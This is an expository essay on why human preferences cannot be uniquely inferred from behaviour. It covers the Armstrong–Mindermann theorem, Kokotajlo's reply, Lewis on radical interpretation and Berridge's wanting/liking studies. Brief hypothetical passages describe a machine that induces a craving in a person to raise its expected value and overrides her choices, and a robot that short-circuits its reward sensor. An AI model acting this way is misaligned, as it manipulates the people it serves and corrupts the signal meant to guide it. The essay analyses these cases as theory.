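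Collecting more data under the same rules helps only with what behaviour can reveal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features, and prove that the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. But they measure error in a way that gives more importance to combinations of weights that affect behaviour more, and ignores combinations that have no effect. The error can therefore approach zero while the learner remains completely wrong about the combinations that have no effect.

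Finally, a learner can choose the simplest reward function that fits. Shehab and colleagues study people whose rewards may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because there is a separate V for every moment. They present an efficient algorithm that finds a reward function with the fewest changes, and an approximate method for finding one built from the fewest features. In small simulated worlds, the resulting rewards were easier to interpret and more useful in new settings than those from existing methods. Preferring few changes is reasonable if people's values rarely change. But simplicity can mislead a learner as easily as an anchor can. A learner that preferred reward functions with the fewest distinct values would settle on −0.693 for every button in every room, and conclude that Clara has the same reward function as Ruth.

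## What the behaviour of an imperfect person leaves open

Anna eats cake in the evening and then says she wanted fruit. A learner that assumes she plans perfectly has to conclude that she wanted the cake. Most people would say she prefers fruit but gives in to temptation. To conclude this, a learner must infer how she plans as well as her reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour cannot determine both, and that looking for the simplest explanation does not help.

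This ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the learner watches Anna in. Jamming a door revealed Clara's rewards because the learner already knew how Clara would respond to any reward function, but it does not know this about Anna.

### Splitting a policy in two

Suppose the learner knows Anna's complete policy, π, and what each of her actions leads to. It can already predict everything she will do, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. It still has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π, meaning that the planner turns the reward function into her behaviour. Such a pair is a *decomposition* of her policy, and is *compatible* with it.

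Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R. So all of Anna's behaviour is compatible with her wanting fruit, wanting cake or wanting nothing.

The problem does not depend on a planner that ignores its input, which some might not count as a planner at all. Suppose that Anna only ever chooses between cake and fruit, and that the learner considers three reward functions: she wants fruit, she wants cake, or she doesn't care. A planner assigns either cake or fruit to each of the three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners. If she eats cake, each reward function is compatible with four of the eight. A learner that considered all eight equally likely would therefore learn nothing about her wants from what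 she ate. It has to treat some planners as more likely than others, and it cannot get those probabilities from her policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann described their result as an instance of Hume's problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what Anna wants is a fact about Anna, but the theorem does not depend on it. The theorem begins the separate argument needed for Yudkowsky's third step, in the case of a machine that knows everything people do and nothing else about them.

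### The cost of guessing wrong

A policy's *regret* is how much less reward it collects than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann took a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines whose reward signal may be faulty. Whatever the machine does, its regret is at least half the worst regret any policy could have under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

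The proof pairs each reward function with its opposite. Take the R for which the gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m, is widest. If the machine's policy collects G under R, it collects −G under −R. The best possible total under −R is −m, so the two regrets are M − G and G − m. They add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any policy can have, so at least one of them is half of that or more. (Everitt and colleagues used rewards between 0 and 1 and paired R with 1 − R, but the reasoning is the same.)

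Suppose a machine chooses Anna's snack on ten evenings. Either fruit is worth 1 to her and cake −1, or the other way round. The highest possible regret is 20, from serving the wrong food every time. If the machine serves fruit on seven evenings and cake on three, its regret is 6 if she wants fruit and 14 if she wants cake. If it tosses a coin each evening, its expected regret is 10 in either case, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret.

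Everitt and colleagues described a household robot that gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, where the water short-circuits its sensor. Either this reading or the one it gets for baking cakes may be wrong, and without more information the robot cannot tell which. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar theorem. In its simplest example, a machine is rewarded for being in one of two states, but nobody knows which, and the machine can do no better than alternate between them.

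*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) applies this reasoning to a machine that has an archive of someone's past. If two possible worlds would produce the same archive but call for different actions, the machine's probabilities of choosing correctly in each cannot add up to more than 1, so in at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, however long the archive is. Reliable statements of preference, or experiments, could distinguish the worlds.

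All of these are worst cases. A machine with good reason to be 95% sure that Anna wants fruit could serve fruit every evening and would probably be right. But her behaviour alone cannot justify that confidence.

### Five explanations of one cake

Theorems of this kind, known as *no free lunch* theorems, are common and rarely worry anyone. Endlessly many rules fit any finite series of observations, and people deal with this by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not solve the problem for decompositions, because some plainly wrong ones are very simple. A learner could apply the preference through a *simplicity prior*, which halves a pair's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that outputs it, but it would still face this problem.

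Suppose that Anna makes three choices a day. At noon she can have fruit or cake, and she eats fruit. In the evening she can have either again, and she eats cake. When someone asks her later what she wanted that evening, she can answer "fruit" or "cake", and she says "fruit". At least five decompositions explain all three choices:

- *Reasonable.* She wants fruit, and wants to answer truthfully. Her planner picks the better action, except in the evening, when it picks the worse one.
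- *Indifferent.* She wants nothing, so every reward is zero. Her planner outputs her actual policy whatever the rewards are.
- *Greedy.* She gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for doing anything else. Her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- *Anti-greedy.* She gets −1 for doing whatever she does and 0 for doing anything else. Her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.
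- *Flipped.* This reverses both halves of the reasonable pair. She wants to avoid fruit and truthful answers, and her planner picks the worse action, except in the evening, when it picks the better one.

| Choice | Reasonable | Indifferent | Greedy | Anti-greedy | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon, fruit (what she does) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Noon, cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening, fruit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
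| Evening, cake (what she does) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Answers "fruit" (what she does) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Answers "cake" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best menu, noon then evening** | fruit, fruit | anything | fruit, cake | cake, fruit | cake, cake |

A machine that chose Anna's food according to the reasonable pair would serve fruit at both meals. Under the greedy pair it would serve what she already eats, under the anti-greedy pair it would swap her two meals, and under the flipped pair it would serve cake twice. Under the indifferent pair it would have no reason to serve one food over another, or to feed her at all. The four nonzero reward functions lead to all four possible menus, even though the learner knows everything Anna does.

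The mistakes get worse outside the kitchen. A machine with the anti-greedy pair would try to stop Anna from doing whatever she normally does, including drinking when she is thirsty. One with the greedy pair would never find anything to help her with, because that pair treats everything she does as perfect. (The greedy pair is a close relative of Rawat and Rust's "trivial estimator", which also rewards people for what they tend to do.)

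Two opposite reward functions can both be ordinary, even though the flipped pair looks perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann described a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and decides to call Bob's bet. Only four tens would beat her, and Bob is unlikely to hold them, though he has been betting very confidently. Perhaps she wants the money, has worked out the odds from the cards and expects to win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot, has judged his hand from his confidence and expects to lose. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both lead her to call. Her friends could probably tell which is right by watching her on other evenings, but only by relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

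### What the wrong explanations cost

Armstrong and Mindermann called the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs *degenerate*. To see how simple they are, suppose the shortest program for the simplest pair (p, R) compatible with a real person's policy is ten million bits long. We can turn this program into one for the indifferent pair by adding three instructions: apply p to R to get π, write a planner that always outputs π, and attach a reward function of zero. The length of these instructions doesn't depend on how complicated the person is. If they take 300 bits in total, the indifferent pair needs at most 10,000,300 bits.

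We build the greedy pair similarly. We apply p to R to get π, write a reward function that assigns 1 to any action that agrees with π, and pair it with the planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. For the anti-greedy pair, we also add two minus signs. So for some constant c, each degenerate pair is at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair.

The flipped pair uses a planner −p that treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so whenever (p, R) is compatible with a policy, (−p, −R) is too. Flipping a pair takes two minus signs, and flipping it again restores the original, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. In Anna's case, "the better action, except in the evening" and "the worse action, except in the evening" are equally long.

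These proofs are correct, but a constant is not always negligible. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 20 bits longer than another is about a million times less likely. The proofs establish that the degenerate pairs are close in length to the simplest pair, but not which pair is simplest. If the reasonable pair were the simplest by 20 bits, a learner that preferred simple explanations would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also depends on their conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complicated than the degenerate ones.

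### Languages and running times

The constant c depends on the language used to write the programs. In an artificial language, the single digit 0 might stand for the reasonable pair, and every other pair might need a very long name. A learner using this language would get the right answer immediately. Armstrong and Mindermann excluded such cases by calling a language *c-reasonable* if the constructions above never add more than c bits to a pair. They thought it intuitively clear that ordinary programming languages have a small c. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open question.

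Excluding the artificial language seems fair, since its designer must already have known the answer. But people's everyday concepts may be a similar language, in which "she gave in to temptation" conveys both a planner and a reward function.

Another way to save simplicity might be to count a program's running time as well as its length. The greedy planner finds the best action by comparing each available action with π, so with five actions it runs π five times. One standard measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, so running π five times instead of once adds only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5). A harsher measure adds the running time itself. In reply, Armstrong and Mindermann allowed the planner to read the reward function's code, detect that it only wraps a copy of π, and run π once. The indifferent pair does not need this trick because it already runs π only once.

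Limiting the complexity of one half of the pair does not help either. The indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward function, and the greedy pair has about the simplest planner. A rule that both halves must be similarly complicated would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them, such as a planner that is indifferent about some of Anna's choices and greedy about the rest. Armstrong later remarked that two bits of extra information would be enough to exclude the degenerate pairs. Nearly degenerate pairs would then take their place, and anyone who excluded all of those too would have specified the right pair by hand.

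*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reaches a compatible conclusion about how much learners can infer when they have a particular model of behaviour. Its analysis remains largely unchanged when learners also have prior knowledge about the reward function, or a built-in tendency to find some reward functions rather than others.

### Is the reasonable pair complicated?

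Armstrong and Mindermann gave three reasons for their conjecture. One is that human irrationality is complicated. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2004), people wrote down the last digits of their social security numbers, and those irrelevant digits affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. This effect is called *anchoring*. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong anchoring is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most prone to it. It has to do the same for every other bias.

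Another reason is that people's judgements about rationality depend on who is judging. When the psychologist Joan Miller (1984) asked Americans and Indians to explain the same behaviour, the two groups' explanations differed systematically. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a version of Allais's lotteries, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions can also affect how people describe their own values. A decomposition that matched someone's judgements would therefore contain information about that person's culture, character and recent conversations, as well as about Anna.

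The last reason is that philosophers, economists and psychologists have looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and have not found one. The most explicit attempt, the economists' notion of *revealed preference*, assumes that people want what they choose, but someone who fails to achieve a goal did not necessarily want to fail.

These are reasons to think that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture is about how much the pair adds to the policy, which is complicated too. Armstrong addressed this more directly in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, claiming that people's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy. The extra information must come from what he called *normative assumptions*, about what counts as a preference or a mistake. A reader objected that human behaviour contains a great deal of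 information, most of it irrelevant to what people want. The reply was that "humans are always fully rational" also explains all of that behaviour, and is strictly simpler than any explanation that includes biases.

A *bias function* gives the amount by which a person's choice falls short of the best one in each situation. For Anna's three choices, the reasonable pair gives shortfalls of 0, 1 and 0, the greedy pair gives 0 every time, and the anti-greedy pair gives 1 every time. For a whole human life, the reasonable pair's bias function would be non-trivial almost everywhere. In a later discussion, Armstrong compared this to two compressed files. Both unpack into the same photograph, but one also contains a second, detailed photograph, so it has to be larger unless someone can easily work out the second photograph from the first.

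We can state that exception precisely. Anyone who has a pair (p, R) can calculate π from it with a very short program. Apart from a comparatively small term, it follows that

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π)

The degenerate pairs have a small K(p, R | π), because a few instructions can build them from the policy. The conjecture is true if K(p, R | π) is large for the reasonable pair. But this repeats the third of Yudkowsky's steps, with the human policy as everything the machine knows. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs independently support the claim that behaviour leaves something out, but their case that it leaves out *a lot* relies on the same kind of evidence as Yudkowsky's.

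### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the conjecture might be false, because the simplest way to generate a person's policy π may be to describe what she wants and how she pursues it. In that case, the shortest program for π already contains the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs are built from π, so their programs would contain the reasonable pair plus a few extra instructions. A learner that searched for the shortest program would therefore find the reasonable pair first.

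He thought Armstrong and Mindermann's three reasons left this possibility open. The reasonable pair could be extremely complicated and still be the simplest way to generate something that looks even more complicated. It could contain information that the policy does not, as any method of generating something does. The failure to find a simple rule proves little, since physicists have not found all the laws of nature either.

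Kokotajlo also argued that the same reasoning would imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics, a conclusion few people draw. A physical theory consists of laws and initial conditions, which together produce every event in the history of the universe. We can construct a degenerate theory that ignores the initial conditions and whose only law is a list of all those events. A program that uses the true theory to generate this list is hardly longer than the true theory itself. The flipped pair has counterparts in physics too, because we can make two changes to any theory that cancel each other out.

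Armstrong answered that physicists are trying to predict what happens, and that unlimited data would solve their problem. A learner with Anna's complete policy already has unlimited data and still has to choose a decomposition. Kokotajlo replied that physicists also want to know what *would* have happened in other circumstances, which requires laws even if they know every actual event. This is true, but π already includes what Anna would do in circumstances that never arise. It leaves out what she would do if she wanted something else, or if she had the same wants and no weakness for cake. Changing her circumstances can test such a claim only if someone already knows which changes affect her wants and which affect her planner.

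Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the bias function from the policy, but he thought the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what was in dispute, because if his own hypothesis were true, the bias function would add almost no complexity once the policy was specified.

Kokotajlo seems right that the conjecture remains unproved. Nobody has ever looked for the shortest program that generates a human being's behaviour, so the failure to find a simple rule is weak evidence about what that program contains. But his hypothesis is also hard to believe, because the shortest program might describe a genome and an upbringing and have no separate part for a reward function. Another participant in the discussion would have been astonished if a reward function in people's heads drove their behaviour. Kokotajlo did not believe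 the hypothesis either. He expected a mature theory of the mind to have many components, and people to argue about which of them a machine should serve and which it should try to improve on.

A learner also could not check the hypothesis by watching people, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. A learner that trusted the simplest pair would be assuming something about how human minds work, and might happen to be right.

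### Restricting the planner

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers what an observer can learn from people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It assumes that her average loss per choice, compared with always choosing her favourite, shrinks towards zero, which is a weaker assumption than perfect planning. The observer can then use a simple rule and suppose that her favourite is whatever she chose last. If her total loss is at most f(T) after T choices, an observer who picks films for her by this rule will lose at most 1 + f(T).

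However, the observer cannot learn how much she likes each of the other genres. For any method of estimating this, there is some viewer for whom the total error grows in proportion to T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained a guarantee about the full reward function only by assuming that her mistakes follow a particular pattern, in which she comes to choose better options more often according to a fixed formula.

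Even the weaker assumption rules out mistakes that people keep making. If fruit is worth 1 more to Anna than cake but she eats cake every evening, then after a thousand evenings she has lost 1,000, and her average loss is still 1 per evening. The assumption does not allow this, so the observer will resolve the ambiguity by concluding that she wants cake.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studied the comparisons that companies use to train chatbots, in which people read two answers and pick the better one. In Xing's model, the log odds that someone picks answer i over answer j are

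default + attention × (value of i − value of j)

The default covers habits such as preferring the longer answer, and attention measures how much of the real difference the person notices. For any values and any levels of attention, subtracting the second term from the observed log odds gives a default that reproduces the observed choices exactly. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem in another setting, where the default corresponds to the planner that ignores its input. An even split between two answers may mean that they are equally good, or that one is much worse in a way that few people notice. More votes, a larger model or a prior over reward functions would not resolve this ambiguity.

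Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose also that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C because C's faults are obvious. The majority is right in each comparison. But the standard method, which gives each answer a single score, ranks B first because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

Xing also looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing them. No set of scores, one per model, fitted the votes, even allowing for chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention would explain this, but so might the mix of many users and questions in the data.

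Other kinds of behaviour can add information that choices lack. Xing reanalysed 31,854 judgements by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, since people took longer when the bars were nearly tied. The researchers knew the true angles, but a machine using Anna's hesitation in the same way would have to assume that she hesitates because the options are close in value, not because she is struggling with temptation.

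### When the machine can change what people do

A complete policy also includes what Anna would do after seeing manipulative advertisements or taking a drug. Suppose a machine gives her a craving for cake, and she then eats cake all day. She may now want cake and be pursuing it rationally, or she may want fruit as much as before but the machine has damaged her ability to act on that preference. Her policy is compatible with both explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine may have a reason to create such a situation even if it thinks the first explanation is unlikely.

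For example, suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to a craving leaving her real wants unchanged. Leaving her alone is worth 10. Making her crave something plentiful and giving her as much of it as she likes is worth 50 if the craving is a real want and 7 if it is not. The expected value is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 7 = 11.3, so the machine creates the craving, although by its own estimate this will probably make her worse off.

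If Anna makes mistakes, there is a reason to override her even when the machine has an exact model of what she wants, because it could get her more fruit by taking over her decisions. The obvious objections appeal to her mental integrity and self-determination, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged their framework does not yet capture.

### How people agree about each other's wants

The theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, yet people infer each other's wants every day and often agree. If Anna's friends say that she really wanted fruit, she will confirm it. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn by observation. Armstrong later suggested that evolution has given people similar mental machinery for interpreting one another, which he called an *empathy module*. On this account, Anna's friends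 agree because they have much the same module, and Anna agrees with them because she applies hers to herself.

This would also explain why thinking about what others want helps people predict their behaviour. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argued that people's goals and their expectations of one another evolved together, so a human who works out what Anna wants can predict her behaviour with little extra effort. A machine without those evolved expectations might find it easier to predict her in some other way. Similarly, "Thor is angry" seems a simple explanation of thunder to people who already understand anger, but anyone who had to describe anger from scratch would find it far more complicated than electromagnetism.

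Shared assumptions can be hard to notice. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong described a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article that he thinks is obviously not clickbait, so he corrects the "bug". No fact about the article or its readers' behaviour made this a bug, so the programmer has in effect added some of his own values to the filter. This usually works because people's values are similar. Armstrong expected it to work less well in unfamiliar situations.

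One reader thought the theorem could equally be used to show that computers have no files. A physicist who simulated every particle in a computer could predict what appears on the screen without mentioning files, and could group the particles in countless other ways. Yet files are real enough that people can open them. The analogy is good, but it partly supports Armstrong, because opening a file requires knowing the conventions the machine uses to store it.

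Armstrong went further in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, and claimed that a person's preferences are an interpretation that others choose to adopt, not a fact about the person. He imagined a superintelligent machine that had all the world's video feeds and social science and concluded that humans are fully rational. He wrote of this machine, "It would not be wrong." A critic writing as Veedrac replied that he really does prefer a happy life to one of agony, and that anyone who denies this is mistaken about the world. We can label a thermometer so that higher numbers mean colder, but that does not make temperature a matter of interpretation.

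The theorem does not settle this dispute, because two explanations can fit the same behaviour even if only one of them is true. Armstrong's claim therefore needs support beyond the mathematics. The dispute makes no difference to a machine that has only behaviour to learn from, because even if there is a fact about what Anna wants, the machine cannot identify it from her behaviour.

After the talk in 2020, Daniel Filan asked whether researchers should adopt a richer notion of preference, on which preferring something makes a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that they should, but thought that such structural assumptions leave too many possibilities open. Filan's condition would exclude the anti-greedy pair, on which Anna always does what she likes least, and most of the flipped one, but the greedy pair satisfies it perfectly. A learner that applied the condition strictly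 to every choice would also have to reject the reasonable pair, on which Anna prefers fruit in the evening but eats cake.

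## Whether brains, words and interpretation settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a learner that knows what Anna does but not how she comes to do it. Her friends also know that she has a brain much like theirs, and they understand what she says. A machine could have both kinds of fact too. Philosophers asked what such facts establish long before anyone tried to build a value learner.

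### Radical interpretation

Suppose a stranger shouts the same word whenever a fox runs past. The word may mean "fox", or it may mean "dog" and he keeps mistaking foxes for dogs. An interpreter could work out the word's meaning if she knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if she knew the word's meaning, but at the start she knows neither. The American philosopher Donald Davidson called her task *radical interpretation*. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that she has to work out beliefs and meanings together, and drew an analogy with decision theory, where an observer of choices faces the same problem with beliefs and desires. Under his *principle of charity*, she should look for an interpretation on which the stranger is consistent, mostly right and fond of good things, all by her own standards, so she would take the word to mean "fox".

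David Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed the problem for desires as well. He imagined a man named Karl and a knower who has every physical fact about him, including the charge of each particle in his body, his whole history and which events in him cause which. Lewis wasn't proposing a way to find out what Karl wants. He was asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another. He assumed that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they want, so the physical facts settle the matter as far as anything does. But they settle it only in combination with certain constraints, and he listed six. Two of these bear most directly on desires:

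- *Rationalization.* Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions should have the highest expected utility of those open to him.
- *Charity.* Karl should want roughly what the interpreter would want if she had lived his life. More exactly, there should be one set of basic values that yields roughly her desires when combined with her beliefs, and roughly his when combined with his. The word "roughly" allows for upbringing, which may have taught Karl to like raw eel.

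The other four mostly connect Karl's attitudes with his language. In Anna's case the constraints conflict, because rationalization suggests that she wants the cake she eats, while her words suggest that she wants fruit. Lewis expected such cases. His example was a compulsive thief with confused desires, for whom no interpretation fits every constraint and different compromises give different answers.

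### Bizarre beliefs with bizarre desires

Requiring only that a person's beliefs and desires rationalize her behaviour leaves far too much open, as Lewis showed in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He grouped together possible worlds in which she receives the same evidence and does the same things throughout her life, and which differ only in things she never observes. Her behaviour depends on the total probability she gives to each group and the group's average value to her. An interpreter can therefore exchange the probabilities and values of worlds within a group and still explain everything she does.

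Take a woman who sends money to people in a distant country and will never learn what becomes of them. Two interpretations explain her donation equally well:

| | Reasonable | Perverse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that they suffer if she keeps the money | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that they suffer if she sends it | 10% | 90% |
| Value to her of their doing well | 10 | −10 |
| Value to her of their suffering | −10 | 10 |
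| Expected utility of keeping the money | 6 | 6 |
| Expected utility of sending it | 8 | 8 |

In the perverse interpretation, she wants the strangers to suffer and thinks her money will make that more likely. Similarly, Margaret and Joan's different beliefs and values led them to buy the same insurance. But Lewis's interpreter also knows which of the woman's inner states cause which, and the perverse interpretation fits those facts too.

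Lewis concluded that an interpreter needs a presumption about what people are apt to believe and want. Part of it is that people's attitudes should be reasonable given the lives they have lived. The rest relies on *natural* properties, those that make things really alike, such as having a certain electric charge. His example of an unnatural desire is to want a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to want to live for an even number of weeks. The presumption doesn't make such desires impossible. The cousin who cares only about a hormone level could exist, but an interpreter would need special evidence before ascribing that desire to him.

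Naturalness would also help with a problem with simplicity. Lewis noted that any theory, however complicated, can be stated as one short axiom if the theorist may invent a predicate that applies only in worlds where the theory is true. The same device was used in the artificial language where the digit 0 stood for the reasonable decomposition of Anna's policy. If some properties are objectively more natural than others, a learner has a principled reason to reject that language.

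However, we cannot use naturalness to choose between the two columns of the table, because suffering is about as natural a property as doing well. Only the presumption of reasonableness rules out the perverse column.

### Whose standard is it?

If Lewis is right, naturalness is a fact about the world and depends on neither Karl nor his interpreter. Reasonableness, he admitted, depends on the interpreter's opinion of what Karl ought to want. He defended this by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But he did not think interpreters could choose other constraints. He thought the constraints were platitudes that everyone shares and that define words like "belief" and "desire", so someone who adopted the perverse interpretation of the donor would be misusing the word "want".

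This is a good answer to Armstrong's claim that preferences are only a stance that others adopt. Once the meaning of "want" is fixed, what Anna wants may be as much a fact about her as her height. But the answer is less help to a machine, which could have all the physical facts about Karl and still lack the platitudes. The platitudes are extra information, and K(x|y) includes their length even if every human already knows them.

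The platitudes may also fail to single out one answer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the indeterminacy that Quine and Davidson described means that there is never a unique correct way to assign meanings and beliefs. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, considered a case in which anything Karl did would trivially confirm the principles of charity and rationalization, so they would add nothing substantive to the physical facts. Lewis held the opposite view as an article of faith, which he called a "credo". If someone proved to him that two quite different interpretations fitted every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that a constraint was still missing.

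In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) later said that he had framed the problem too individualistically, by considering only the facts about Karl. An interpreter can also look at what a given state does in other creatures of the same kind. If the state Anna is in each evening leads most people to eat fruit, that is some reason to call it a desire for fruit in her too, although someone has to decide which people are enough like her to count.

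### Opening the brain

Armstrong distinguished three levels of access to an agent. *Black-box* access gives a learner the agent's complete policy, as in his theorem with Mindermann. *White-box* access also gives it the agent's internal algorithm, including the parts and how they connect. *Structured white-box* access adds labels for the parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector". A programmer has white-box access if she can read a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string, and structured white-box access if the names are meaningful.

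White-box access provides more information than behaviour alone. Many algorithms produce the same policy, and a perfect brain scan would show which of them Anna runs. It would also show what she would do if a particular circuit stopped working, which her policy does not include. But it would not show whether the circuit belonged to her wants or to her weakness for cake. Armstrong pointed out that if two parts both take in observations and both feed the action selector, someone can swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" without changing the diagram. Someone could even attach both labels to stretches of wiring and call the rest of the brain the action selector, which brings back the indifferent pair.

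Further assumptions exclude many of these labellings, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs and that people who go red in the face and shout are usually angry. Armstrong hoped that a few such assumptions might be enough to separate a brain into plausible modules, but he also described a pessimistic case where preferences, beliefs and biases are so entangled that even a great many examples would not separate them. One reader suggested that preferences may not be part of the algorithm at all, and that only an onlooker ever computes them. Even a clearly defined part may not fit a single label. In Petersen's example, the goal "gather the purple berries" works as a command for the muscles, but for the goal of staying fed it works as a hypothesis about where food is, which evidence can correct.

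### Wanting and liking

Experiments by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues show that a brain can contain two good candidates for what an animal values. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter. The researchers squirted liquids into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat did not have to do anything to get them, then filmed its face and counted these reactions.

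In 1989, Berridge, Venier and Robinson used a toxin to destroy rats' dopamine neurons. The rats stopped eating and would have starved with food in front of them, but they reacted to sugar in their mouths just as positively as healthy rats. In 2003, Peciña and colleagues studied mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their neurons. They ate more than ordinary mice and ran to a sweet reward more directly, with fewer pauses, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it. Berridge calls what dopamine changed in these animals "wanting" and what their faces showed "liking".

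A machine trying to do well by a rat without dopamine would have to choose between the rat's wanting and its liking. It could serve the wanting by leaving the rat alone, or the liking by dripping sugar water into its mouth. More facts about dopamine would not help it decide. Sotala (2016) faced the same choice in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* when he proposed a definition of human values based on the brain. He focused on liking because things that people want but do not like seem closer to compulsions, but he called this an intuition and a preliminary conjecture.

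Wanting and liking can also change. Sotala describes rats that normally neither want nor like very salty water. When they are short of salt they do both, and they start wanting the water before they have tasted it in that state. These experiments were on rodents, and even there the researchers had to assume that a rat's face expresses what it likes. In people, other candidates for the utility function may not correspond to either wanting or liking. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and someone who nurses a dying parent may neither crave the work nor enjoy it.

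### What people say

Asking Anna what she wants can help the machine choose among these candidates only if it assumes that she reports her wants correctly, at least in some conditions. Lewis proposed that people's beliefs normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a reason to deceive. He thought there should be a similar principle for desires but did not quite see how to state it.

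People's reports can be wrong even when they are sincere. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Sotala cites a test in which children point at one of two trays, knowing they will get the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and so receive two. A machine that took their pointing as an informed request would infer that they prefer two treats to five.

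One possible reply is that every measurement rests on assumptions. Veedrac's comparison with temperature, in the discussion under *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, suggests this view, and the history of the thermometer supports it. Checking that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter already requires a thermometer. In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same type gave consistent readings. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different densities agreed well, so he trusted the air thermometers.

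Researchers can treat reports similarly. They can ask Anna the same question on different days and in different words, and check whether her answers predict what she does and what she later regrets. This works well when the question is whether she wants tea or coffee, and assuming that she reports correctly is then no worse than an assumption about mercury.

The comparison breaks down when careful reports disagree. Suppose Anna always says at noon that she wants fruit that evening, always says in the evening that she wants cake, and is always sincere. When two types of thermometer disagree, physicists can ask which one gives simpler laws and better predictions. Better predictions can't decide between Anna's answers, because the machine already predicts both perfectly, and both may be accurate reports of how she feels at the time. To treat the noon answer as what she *really* wants, the machine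 has to assume that people speak with more authority when they are not tempted. If that assumption is wrong, no prediction will fail. The machine could ask Anna which answer should count, but her reply might also depend on whether she gives it at noon or in the evening.

Temperature also has a direction, whatever numbers people write on the scale, because heat flows from hotter things to colder ones. The corresponding law for wants would be that people move towards what they want, but Anna's evenings give us reason to doubt it. Armstrong made a related point about the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which one treats something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict what it will do. We can test that stance by checking its predictions, but Armstrong wanted to work out someone's preferences in order to satisfy them, and accurate predictions don't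 show whether he has identified those preferences correctly.

Veedrac's position is strong for his own example, that he prefers a happy life to one of pure agony. He presumably craves the happy life, would enjoy it more, says he prefers it and would judge it better on reflection, so a machine could use any of these. The assumption about reports therefore matters mainly where these conflict.

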